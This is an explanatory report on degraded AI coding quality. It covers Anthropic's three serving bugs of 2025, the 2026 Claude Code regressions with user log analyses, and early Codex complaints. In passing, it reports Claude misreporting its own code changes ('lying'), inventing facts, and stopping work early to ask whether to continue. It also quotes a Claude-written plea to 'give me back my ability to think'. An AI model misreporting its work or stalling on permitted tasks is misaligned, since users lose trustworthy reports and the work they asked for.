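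## Anthropic's September 2025 report on three faults in its serving system

In August 2025, programmers began to complain that Claude had become worse at writing code. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) quotes one who found that it "ignored its own plan" and describes others who caught it lying about the changes it had made. OpenAI had blamed GPT-4o's flattery mainly on training, but Anthropic's technical report of 17 September traced Claude's decline to three separate bugs in its serving system.

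Anthropic runs Claude on Google's TPUs, NVIDIA's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Customers reach the model through Anthropic's own products and API, or through the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needs its own optimisations, so engineers have to check every change on several combinations of hardware and settings, and a bug can affect only some customers.

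| | Misrouted requests | Stray characters | Compiler fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| Platforms | Anthropic's own, Bedrock, Vertex AI | Anthropic's own | Anthropic's own |
| Fix | 4 September, complete everywhere by 18 September | Rollback on 2 September | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |
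| Published scale | Several figures | None | None |

### Short requests on long-context servers

On 5 August 2025 a bug began sending some ordinary short requests for Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a version of the model with a context window of one million tokens. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and tokens are words or pieces of words. The bug at first affected about 0.8% of all Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and the share rose. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

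Anthropic did not explain why a server set up for long texts gives worse answers to short ones. A reader on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, suggested a cause. A model must track each token's position, and a common way to handle very long texts is to stretch the scale of positions. The reader quoted a warning in the documentation of Qwen3-Next, an open model, that popular software applies the same stretch to every text, which may worsen results on short ones. This would fit the symptoms, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude works this way.

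Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and declared the fault resolved on its status page on 9 September. Customers who read that notice would have assumed that the misrouting was over, but Anthropic was still rolling out the fix. It finished the rollout to its own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September, and to Bedrock by 18 September.

### Stray characters

On 25 August Anthropic put a wrong setting on the TPU servers behind its own API. An optimisation meant to speed up the servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. Anthropic says the fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.

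IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) preserves an Anthropic status message of 29 August that probably concerns the same fault. The message was about a botched upgrade that had degraded Opus 4.1. The models and dates match, although Anthropic never connected the two accounts. If they describe one fault, they differ on some details. Anthropic was still rolling back Opus 4 on 29 August, a day after the end date in the report. It also knew by then that the change had harmed two models, yet Sonnet 4 kept the fault for another four days.

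### How the likeliest word disappeared

Understanding the compiler fault requires knowing how a language model produces text. The model writes one token at a time. At each step, it calculates how likely every token in its vocabulary is to come next, and the serving software picks one at random, with more likely tokens picked more often. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token.

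Anthropic uses top-p sampling to avoid nonsensical output. The software chooses only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. It first has to find the k most likely tokens, an operation called top-k.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the model gives the next token these invented probabilities: "Paris" 0.90, "a" 0.05, "located" 0.03 and "home" 0.015. With a threshold of 0.99, these four tokens stay on the list, and the software picks "Paris" about nine times in ten. If "Paris" drops off the list by mistake, the software must choose among tokens that together had a one-in-ten chance, and the sentence continues oddly.

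In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. Engineers added a workaround for that case and later traced the problem to rounding. Claude's software calculates token probabilities as 16-bit numbers, which hold only two or three significant digits. TPUs do much of their arithmetic in more precise 32-bit numbers, so the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, could switch some steps to 32 bits for speed. Steps that should have identified the same token as most likely were then using slightly different numbers. For example, one step might calculate the highest probability as 0.4012, and the next might keep only tokens with at least that probability. If the second step uses the same probability rounded to 16 bits, which is 0.4004, it drops the most likely token.

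In late August 2025 Anthropic deployed a rewrite that dealt with the rounding. The engineers believed they had fixed the root cause, so they also removed the December workaround. That workaround had been hiding a second bug, in a fast approximate version of top-k.

Chern, Hechtman and colleagues (*TPU-KNN*, 2022) had designed this approximation at Google because exact selection was too slow on the chips they studied. It divides the candidates into bins and keeps only the best one in each, so a good candidate is lost if it shares a bin with a better one. With L bins, the expected share of the true top k that survives is ((L − 1)/L)^(k − 1). For 980 bins and k = 50, that is (979/980)^49, or about 95%. The default target in JAX, the programming library that contains the operation, is also 95%. For k = 1 the formula gives exactly 1, because the best candidate overall is always the best in its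 bin.

The method should therefore lose only lower-ranked tokens, which matter little. Because of the compiler bug, however, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). Whether the bug appeared also depended on what ran before or after the operation and whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

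The engineers had found and repaired a real cause of the lost token, but another cause produced the same symptom. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the change there on 4 September. Complaints from users of Opus 3 led to a second rollback on 12 September. The company could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there too. It then switched to exact top-k, which needed much less computation than it once had, and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

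### 0.8%, 16% or 30%

Anthropic published figures only for the misrouted requests, and they range from trivial to alarming:

- 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at the start
- 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour
- about 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests in the period, each of whom had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server
- 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock at the peak
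- less than 0.0004% of requests on Vertex AI, or fewer than four in a million

Failures in a small share of requests can affect a large share of users. If 0.8% of requests fail at random, a user who sends 45 requests has about a 30% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.992^45).

| Requests sent | Chance of at least one failure at 0.8% | Chance at 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 29% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 83% |
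| 45 | 30% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 55% | over 99.9% |

The match with Anthropic's 30% is a coincidence, because its requests were not misrouted at random. Routing was "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a user, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. If 1,000 people each sent 45 requests in a single conversation, an error rate of 0.8% would mean 360 misrouted requests. Scattered at random, these would affect about 300 people, most of them once. If every conversation stayed on its first server, all 360 would come from eight people, and the wrong server would answer everything they sent. Anthropic's routing was somewhere in between.

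Stickiness alone would thus have pushed the share of users well below 30%. But the figure also covers the days after 29 August, when the rate was much higher, and heavy Claude Code users may send far more than 45 requests a month.

Readers on Hacker News argued about what the 30% figure meant. One said that 70% of users were unaffected and that a single bad message was "basically nothing". Others replied that sticky routing made a single bad message unlikely, and that Anthropic had given no upper limit on the number of bad messages. Another suspicion was that the 30% was calculated using dormant accounts, so the share of active users affected would be higher. An Anthropic employee answered that the figure covered only people who had made a request, and that the company had reworded the report to make this clear.

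Anthropic did not publish how many bad messages a typical affected user received or how much worse those messages were. It also gave no rate for the stray characters or the compiler fault, so readers can't tell whether the misrouting did the most harm or was just the easiest to count.

### Why detection took weeks

Before fully releasing a change, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the model, and releases the change to a small group. These checks did not catch the faults. Anthropic wrote that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which hides the damage when a test scores only the final result.

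Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, deal with the noise by comparing a model's answers before and after a change, question by question. Suppose a model gets half of 1,000 questions right, and after a change its score drops by three percentage points. If engineers treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so the drop could easily be chance. But both versions answered the same questions, and they may differ on only 100 of them, with the new version worse on 65 and better on 35. If each of those 100 were equally likely to go either way, the new version would do worse on 65 or more less than once in 500 tries, so the drop is almost certainly real. With this method, the Amazon researchers could detect losses of accuracy as small as 0.3%.

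Even that might not have caught the misrouting in early August. If accuracy had fallen from 50% to 25% on the wrong servers, misrouting 0.8% of requests would have lowered the overall score by just 0.2 points. Misrouting 16% would have lowered it by four points, which a good test could detect if its questions were routed the same way as customers' requests. For this reason, Anthropic now promises to run quality evaluations continuously on the live system.

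Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation, because engineers often could not see the exchange that had gone wrong, especially if the user had not submitted it as feedback. The rules help explain why the bugs were hard to reproduce, but less so why monitoring missed them, since Anthropic could have sent its own test questions through the live system without reading users' conversations.

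The faults also overlapped, and each had different symptoms and hit different models and platforms at different rates. One user in a Hacker News thread reported that in early August Claude had stopped recognising a database tool it had used for months unless the user mentioned the tool. Misrouting or a change in the user's own setup could have caused this. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, because such changes are normally harmless.

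Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), thought Anthropic was drawing the wrong lesson. He saw no sign of unit tests (small automatic checks on single pieces of code). The published test for the compiler bug only printed its results for a person to read, and the promised remedy was mostly more evaluations of the whole model. His point is strongest for the compiler bug, since an automatic check that top-k keeps the most likely token might have caught it, although a simple check can miss a bug that depends on batch size. Anthropic did add a test for the stray characters to its deployment process.

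Anthropic also promised better tools for investigating users' reports. Users complained again the next spring. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes those complaints to three changes to the product around the model.

### "We never reduce model quality"

Many customers suspected that Anthropic was saving money or computing power. According to The Decoder, some thought the company was deliberately throttling Claude, and others thought it had switched to quantized models, which store their weights less precisely and need less computing power to run. The suspicion had some circumstantial support. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, acknowledged on LinkedIn that the company had capacity problems through much of July and August. New limits on Claude Code use also took effect on 28 August, a day before the complaints jumped.

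Anthropic wrote in its report, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." In its status notice of 9 September, the company had made the narrower claim that it never "intentionally" degrades quality. The difference matters because Anthropic's own account shows that changes made to handle demand can lower quality by accident. In the message that IsDown preserved, Anthropic said that it often makes changes to improve efficiency and throughput (the amount of work its servers get through), while always intending to keep quality the same. An optimisation for speed caused the stray characters, and Anthropic had also adopted approximate top-k for speed.

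Server load may also have affected answers. Willison (2025) quoted research from the AI company Thinking Machines, which found that the same question can get different answers mainly because the number of requests in a batch varies with load. The compiler bug occurred only at certain batch sizes, so a user could have received worse answers at a busy hour, or at a quiet one, without any decision by Anthropic to lower quality. Anthropic's denial is credible as a statement about policy, but the evidence in the report does not support a promise that load never affects quality.

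Outsiders could check parts of the account. Users with saved conversations could look for stray characters and compare the dates with those in the report. Engineers could confirm that the compiler setting behind the rounding problem exists and is on by default, and they could run a short program Anthropic published that reproduces the top-k bug. These checks could not prove what ran on the company's servers in August or what its managers had decided.

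Researchers can also test whether quality changes with the time of day. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) reports that when a fixed version of GPT-4o was repeatedly given the same physics task, its average score appeared to vary with the hour and the weekday. Nobody seems to have published a similar series for Claude that covers August 2025, and it would not have revealed a motive.

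Small faults are hard to detect from outside. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes an audit that looks for providers secretly substituting a different model for some requests. With 200 requests, it usually detects the substitution when it affects 10% of requests. At 0.8%, about one in five such audits would not include a single affected answer. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), which cites the Anthropic case, proposes a more sensitive method. It uses prompts for which two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, so a tiny change in the system visibly shifts the answers.

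But detecting a change does not explain it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 connections to models every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When asked about some of them, two providers replied that they could not share details. To rule out deliberate degradation, an investigator would need Anthropic's deployment records and internal instructions, which the company has not published. The question of deliberate degradation came up again in April 2026, when Anthropic conceded in a press statement that "compute is a constraint across the entire industry", according to Fortune, but blamed Claude Code's faults on specific technical causes.

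### Praise from engineers and complaints from customers

Engineers outside Anthropic mostly admired the report. InfoQ reported that Clive Chan of OpenAI congratulated everyone who had worked on the debugging and the write-up. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether running Claude on three kinds of chip was worth the slower development and worse customer experience. Willison (2025) was "really glad" of the detail but thought that Anthropic's reputation for reliability had suffered notably.

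Customers were angrier, especially about the delay. In *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), written eight days before the full report, a Claude Code user complained that the company had stayed silent while its forums filled with people cancelling their subscriptions. That was a little unfair, since Anthropic had posted its notice about Opus 4.1 on 29 August, but it did not acknowledge the Sonnet 4 fault, which began on 5 August, until September. The user also demanded a postmortem with exact causes and times, refunds, and a public chart of coding quality. The September report largely met the first demand but did not address refunds or the chart.

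On Hacker News, a subscriber on the $200-a-month plan complained that Anthropic had offered no credits, even though the service had at times seemed less useful than ChatGPT's $20 plan. Another commenter replied that the terms of service don't guarantee any particular quality of answer. Customers can claim for the minutes of service they lose in an outage, but it is hard to prove that an answer was degraded and even harder to work out how much money the customer lost as a result.

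Some users doubted that the trouble was over. One said that Claude Code still got worse around noon Eastern time, and counted 50 incidents on the company's status page in July and 40 in August. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* concluded that the report had proved users right. The report did confirm the general decline, but not every complaint. On 9 September Anthropic was still looking into complaints about Opus 4.1, its most capable model at the time, and the angry Claude Code user said it lost track of a 7,000-word document after 2,000 words. The only fault in Opus 4.1 that the final report confirmed ended on 28 August, and Anthropic did not say what it had concluded about the later complaints.

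## Claude Code in spring 2026: users' measurements and the company's report

In spring 2026 Claude Code's users complained of another decline, and this time one of them had measured it. On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed an issue (a public problem report) on Claude Code's GitHub page. In its title she called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates", and within days the issue had more than 2,200 reactions, according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Three weeks later, Anthropic published a report in which it blamed three changes it had made to the product in March and April, after the February updates Laurenzo had complained about.

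### Who did the analysis

Laurenzo posted under the name stellaraccident. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* explains that people identified her because she had linked to that account on LinkedIn. Journalists credited the analysis to her or, in TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, to her company.

The data in Laurenzo's issue came from Ben Vanik, a programmer who published the same figures on GitHub in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). He noted there that Claude had produced the text from his data. The text ends with a message signed by Claude Opus 4.6: "Please give me back my ability to think." On Hacker News, a user called noxa claimed to have written the report in Laurenzo's issue and linked to a script in Vanik's account, so noxa is very probably Vanik.

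It seems that Vanik supplied the logs, Claude analysed them and wrote the text, and Laurenzo filed it. The figures therefore describe one engineer's work, not a survey of AMD's programmers. Laurenzo added that every senior engineer on her team had reported similar experiences, but she gave no measurements for them. Claude's authorship adds no inside knowledge, since it wrote in the closing message that it could not tell from the inside whether it was thinking deeply.

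### What the logs contain

Claude Code saves a record of each session on the user's computer. Vanik's analysis covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April 2026. They contain 17,871 thinking blocks, in which Claude writes out its reasoning before it acts, and 234,760 tool calls, in which it reads a file, edits one or runs a command.

| | 30 January – 12 February | 13 February – 7 March | 8 – 23 March |
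|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Reversals such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Changing a file without reading it tends to break nearby code. Vanik found, for example, that Claude had inserted new code between a function and the comment that described it.

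To measure early stopping, Vanik used a script that searched Claude's last message for phrases such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue" and, when it found one, made Claude keep working. The script intervened 173 times after 8 March and never before, although the breakdown by type adds up to 149 and the daily counts to 176. The lack of earlier interventions is a bigger problem than the mismatched totals, because Vanik built the script in response to the behaviour, added each phrase after an incident, and did not say when he first ran it. If he installed it around 8 March, it recorded nothing earlier because it was not yet running.

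Thinking length was harder to measure, because readable reasoning began to disappear from the logs on 5 March and was gone by 12 March. Each block still had a signature, a string of characters attached to the reasoning. In 7,146 blocks that had both, the length of the signature and the length of the text had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Vanik's analysis used this to estimate the missing text, so that a signature of 1,464 characters stood for about 553 characters of thinking. The estimated medians were:

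- about 2,200 characters from 30 January to 8 February
- about 720 in late February
- about 560 from 1 to 5 March
- about 600 from 12 March

On these figures, thinking had shrunk by two-thirds before any text disappeared, and it hardly changed afterwards.

### How much the numbers can bear

Some people suspected that Claude had not changed. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) raised the possibility of habituation, in which users get used to a tool that once felt magical and start to notice its flaws. Disenchanted users may well interrupt more often, but their mood doesn't directly change how many files Claude reads before an edit, so the reading figures are the best evidence in the issue.

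The users' measurements have a weak baseline, however. In the good period, 72 edits to unread files made up 6.2% of all edits, which implies a total of about 1,160 edits. Each of the two later periods had more than 14,000. The weekly figures are also erratic. Claude read 21.8 files per edit in the week of 26 January and 6.3 the week after. This was the steepest fall in the series, and it happened before the February change that Anthropic later named as a possible cause. The baseline also starts on 30 January, before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so the comparison probably mixes two models.

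Vanik also changed how he worked. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time. In early March he began running five to ten or more, across ten projects, with some agents starting others to do research for them. An agent that delegates its research reads fewer files itself, and it is unclear whether the ratio counts the files read by the agents it starts.

The most striking figure in the analysis is an 80-fold rise in requests to Claude from February to March. Vanik's text attributes it partly to this expansion and partly to Claude's repeated failures. But the February records are probably incomplete, since they list only 1,498 requests for 5,608 prompts, and a prompt normally triggers at least one request.

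These weaknesses make the size of the decline very uncertain, but they don't explain why several different measures got worse together over two months.

### Anthropic's first reply

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on GitHub and copied his answer to Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He thanked the author for the depth of the analysis but disputed part of it. He wrote that the reasoning was missing only because the display had changed. He said Claude still thought as before, but answers were faster because Anthropic no longer had to summarize its reasoning for display. He suggested that Claude had misread the logs because it saw no thinking in them.

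That objection applies to the estimates for later in March, which assume that signatures kept the same relationship to thinking after the text disappeared. It doesn't apply to the February figures, because all the reasoning was still visible until 4 March. Cherny also mentioned summaries, and if the text in the earlier logs was a summary, Vanik had measured the length of summaries rather than of the reasoning behind them.

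Cherny then named two changes that could have reduced thinking. On 9 February, with Opus 4.6, Anthropic had made adaptive thinking the default, so that the model decides how long to think instead of working to a fixed budget. On 3 March, it had lowered the default effort level, a setting that trades longer thinking against speed and cost, from high to medium. He described both as February changes, but the effort change came too late to explain a fall in that month. Adaptive thinking does fit the timing, because Vanik's baseline for thinking length ends on 8 February, the day before it became the default.

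Cherny defended medium effort as "a sweet spot" for most users and wrote that Anthropic should ideally have chosen it from the start. Users had seen a notice about it and could switch back.

A few hours later, bcherny said he had read five bad sessions that a user had sent in. Each request had used high effort, so the lower default was not the cause. He said the evidence pointed to adaptive thinking "under-allocating reasoning on certain turns". Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He said his team was investigating and gave users a setting that turned adaptive thinking off.

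Five sessions is a small sample. One user said the setting made a huge difference, but the user who had submitted the sessions tried it and still got poor answers. Even so, Anthropic's head of Claude Code had identified a likely fault that changing the effort level would not fix.

### The lower default effort

In its report of 23 April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes. The first was the lower default effort level, which the company dated to 4 March. Some users of Opus 4.6 had found that Claude thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen.

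In this case, Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" and much faster answers on most tasks, and the company decided that the added speed was worth the loss. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added several reminders that users could change the setting, but most stayed on medium.

Anthropic changed its opinion of medium effort several times in under three months. At the February launch, its *Claude Opus 4.6* listed high as the default and recommended medium to people who found that the model overthought. In March, the company wrote in release notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, that medium "works well for most tasks". In early April, Cherny wished that it had been the default all along. On 23 April, Anthropic called it "the wrong tradeoff".

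Anthropic said it reversed the change because users had told it they would rather have more intelligence by default and choose lower effort for simple tasks. It cited no new test results. Anthropic has not published its test scores, so outsiders can't judge whether the loss was slight. An average over many tasks can also hide a larger loss on the long, difficult jobs that Vanik and Laurenzo complained about.

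According to the report, the company reversed the change on 7 April. But Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) describes a narrower reversal that day, which made high effort the default again for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who used Claude Code with an API key or through a cloud platform. Individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans got it back for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in version 2.1.117 (NewReleases, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*), which claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.117* (2026) dates to 22 April. Anthropic's weekly notes confirm that the default for these subscribers had been medium until then.

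So the lower default lasted seven weeks for those subscribers instead of five, and continued past 20 April, the date by which Anthropic said it had resolved all three issues.

### The fault that kept erasing reasoning

The second change, on 26 March, was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, after an hour's pause, to make idle conversations cheaper to resume. Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of a recent conversation, called a cache, so that each new request costs less. They delete the copy after a period of inactivity, and the next request has to process the whole conversation again. Clearing old reasoning shortens the conversation, which makes that request cheaper.

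The bug repeated the clearing on every later request in the session, leaving only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning behind its current step.

The shortened conversations also stopped matching the cache, so they took more computation to process. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. Two other faults may have contributed, since the changelog for 1 April lists fixes for both and says they made requests miss the cache. One had existed since version 2.1.69, the next version number after the one that announced medium effort.

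The erasing fault got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automatic test, and the company's own use of the product. Anthropic gave three reasons:

- It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.
- An experiment running only inside the company made it harder to reproduce.
- A separate change to the way Claude Code displays thinking suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so staff did not see it even when they tested the public version.

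Anthropic did not say whether the display change also suppressed the fault for customers. If it did, many of them never had the fault. The company also did not say whether this was the display change that Cherny had described. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed it on 10 April. Afterwards they gave the faulty code to Anthropic's automated reviewer. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

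### The word limits

On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which was wordier than its predecessor, and added the length limits to Claude Code's system prompt. The limits were 25 words between tool calls and 100 words for most final answers. Anthropic had tested them internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality.

The tests covered too little to detect the damage. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limits on 20 April.

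Anthropic did not name the evaluation, say how many others it had run, or explain whether 3% meant percentage points or a share of the earlier score. Anyone who runs enough tests will find a small drop somewhere by chance. Both models' scores fell, which makes chance less likely, but Anthropic did not give the number of questions, which would have helped readers judge for themselves. The 3% drop is the only measured effect on quality in the report. Anthropic gave no figure for the harm from medium effort or from the erased reasoning, and unlike in September 2025, it did not say how many users were affected.

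### The two accounts together

| Change | Vanik's analysis | Cherny's replies | Report of 23 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive thinking, 9 February | Estimated thinking down 67% by late February | A possible cause; later, too little reasoning on some turns | Not mentioned |
| Medium effort, 3 or 4 March | No clear further fall in thinking; fewer files read per edit | "A sweet spot" | "The wrong tradeoff" |
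| Reasoning text hidden, 5–12 March | Linked to the decline | Display only | Not listed as a cause |
| Erased reasoning, 26 March | Logs end six days later | Not mentioned | Confirmed |
| Word limits, 16 April | After the logs end | Not yet made | Confirmed |

Both sides agree that Claude Code got worse in March and that less thinking was part of the reason. The data fit Cherny's explanation of the hidden text better than Vanik's, because the estimated length of the thinking stayed about the same while the text disappeared.

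The main gap in the company's report is February, when Vanik measured most of the fall in thinking. The report lists no change before 4 March. Adaptive thinking would be the most obvious explanation. Anthropic may have investigated it and found that it wasn't a general problem, or may have considered it a property of the new model rather than a fault in Claude Code. Readers can't tell, because the company published no result from the investigation Cherny had announced. The day after the report came out, Anthropic told Fortune that it had documented the technical causes "in full" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*).

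Some complaints fit one of the confirmed faults. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote that Claude had been sloppy and repetitive for two weeks even at maximum effort, which the lower default effort can't explain. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quoted him on 14 April, so those two weeks probably overlapped with the fault that erased Claude's reasoning.

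Other complaints fit the company's account less well. Anthropic said that its API was unaffected, which would confine the trouble to its own products. But in the thread under Cherny's reply, one programmer reported using a different harness since December and still finding Claude unusable for the past month. Another reported the same decline through Copilot, a rival coding tool. Neither had run a controlled test, but their reports are a reason to doubt that changes to Claude Code caused all the problems.

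### Did Anthropic cut thinking according to load?

On Hacker News, noxa made a stronger claim than any in the list of measurements. He wrote that Anthropic had "switched thinking to be variable by load" and hidden the thinking text so that nobody would notice. He said thinking had been at about a tenth of its former depth for a month, while the analysis estimated about 27% of its former depth.

Vanik's text includes a test of whether Anthropic rationed thinking when its servers were busy. If it did, Claude should have thought less during American working hours. Before 8 March, the estimated median was 553 characters of thinking in working hours and 607 in the evening and at night, a small difference in the expected direction. Afterwards it was 589 in working hours and 485 outside them, the opposite of the expected pattern.

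The analysis also compared individual hours. The ratio between the best and worst hour had grown from 2.6 to 8.8, which Claude interpreted as a sign of "a load-sensitive allocation system". But the highest value, at 1 a.m., comes from only 13 thinking blocks, and the next highest, at 6 a.m., from 50, while the other hours had hundreds each. Without those two hours, the longest median signature is 2,616 characters and the shortest 988, a ratio of about 2.6, the same as before.

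The text also argues that time of day hadn't mattered while thinking "was allocated generously", but the numbers contradict this. Typical thinking in the earlier period was 553 to 607 characters, hardly more than later, because most of the thinking blocks from that period date from after the February drop.

Even a real daily pattern would not have shown that Anthropic rationed thinking when its servers were busy. The logs don't record server load, and Vanik probably did different kinds of work at different hours. Adaptive thinking would also make the amount of thinking vary from task to task, even without rationing. A fair test would give Claude the same task at every hour, with the same settings, for weeks.

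A better argument for noxa's suspicion is his statement that he had set effort to maximum and turned adaptive thinking off. If so, neither change Cherny named should have affected him, and something else must have reduced Claude's thinking. But the analysis doesn't record which settings applied on which dates. He also believed that the limits applied to subscriptions but not to customers who pay for each use of the API. Another user asked whether he had tested this directly by running the same prompts through both, but the published analysis contains no such comparison.

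Anthropic repeatedly denied the charge. A spokesperson said the company does not degrade its models to serve demand better. Anthropic told Axios that the lower default had nothing to do with a shortage of computing power or with Mythos, a larger model it was then holding back from general release. In its report, the company wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models". It also said it had immediately confirmed that the serving system was unaffected, but it published no evidence for this.

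Anthropic was short of capacity. It told Nolan that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, especially at peak hours. It had tightened usage limits at those hours and was testing removing Claude Code from its $20 plan for about 2% of new subscribers. OpenAI's revenue chief claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic had failed to buy enough capacity, though OpenAI is a competitor and has an interest in saying so.

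None of this shows that a system reduced thinking whenever the servers were busy. A company short of computing power could more simply lower the default for everyone, as Anthropic did on 4 March. Medium effort saved customers time and usage, and it saved Anthropic computing power. The company's report mentioned only the benefits to customers. Those benefits may have been its motive, but the motive can't be inferred from the change alone because both sides benefited.

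### "Gaslit"

Many users were angrier about Anthropic's response in the weeks before the report than about the faults. Several said they felt "gaslit", meaning that Anthropic had made them doubt what they could see for themselves. Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at the AI company Sully.ai, wrote that the Claude Code team had been doing this to anyone who raised concerns, and that such a tool makes you "start questioning the quality of your own work". In Nolan's summary, Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

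The exchanges on Hacker News support part of this. In his first reply, Cherny acknowledged the changes, and he asked users for examples and read them. But he mainly said that people had misunderstood a display change and could adjust their settings. Laurenzo's issue was soon closed, and Cherny's remark about adaptive thinking appeared only in a comment thread that most customers would never see. One user asked Cherny to reopen the issue. Another defended him, noting that he wrote his second reply five hours after the first and with new data.

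Anthropic explained in the report that it began investigating in early March but could not at first reproduce the problems in its tests or its own use of Claude Code. That would account for some of the company's reassurance without assuming it intended to deceive. The explanation is less convincing for medium effort, because the company's tests had already shown some loss of intelligence.

Anthropic also defended itself by pointing to its changelog. Of the three changes in the report, only the lower default appears there. The 26 March entries mention a prompt encouraging people who return after 75 minutes to clear their conversation, but not that Claude Code would automatically delete old reasoning. The changelog also omits the 10 April fix and the 16 April word limits. The 1 April entry states that Claude Code no longer produces thinking summaries by default, but the last readable reasoning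 had disappeared from Vanik's logs nearly three weeks earlier.

LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argued that developers need a signal during an incident, not just a detailed explanation weeks later. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, welcomed the report but called a month's wait "crummy". His team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. Nolan reported the figure without the method behind it. She also cited tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. The older Opus 4.1 had done so in 51%, so the tests are better evidence of Claude's general weakness in security than of any decline that spring.

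On the day of the report, Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers. It promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, to run broad evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might make Claude less intelligent. These measures fit the problems of erased reasoning and word limits well. The problem with medium effort was a decision about how much quality to give up, so more testing helps only if managers then weigh the results differently.

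Vanik had asked in the analysis for a count of the thinking tokens used in each response, which would let customers see for themselves when Claude was thinking less. Anthropic did not include that in its list.

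## Two OpenAI searches for a cause: Codex in 2025 and the goblins in 2026

Both of Anthropic's investigations ended with a short list of specific faults. In October 2025 OpenAI looked into similar complaints about Codex, its programming tool, and reported that no single large fault explained them. Six months later it reported that it had traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to one reward signal. Codex's source code is public, and in both cases people outside the company found something in it that OpenAI had missed or had not announced.

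### Complaints about Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained further for programming, on 15 September 2025. Over the following weeks, more and more users reported that Codex had got worse. One user started a thread called *Codex is rapidly degrading* on OpenAI's forum. This user had written more than 300,000 lines of code with Codex in August, but now found that about two-thirds of tasks in the web version hung or ended with a message that Codex could not do them. Repairing Codex's mistakes used up most of the user's allowance. The user wanted OpenAI to return everything to its late-August state.

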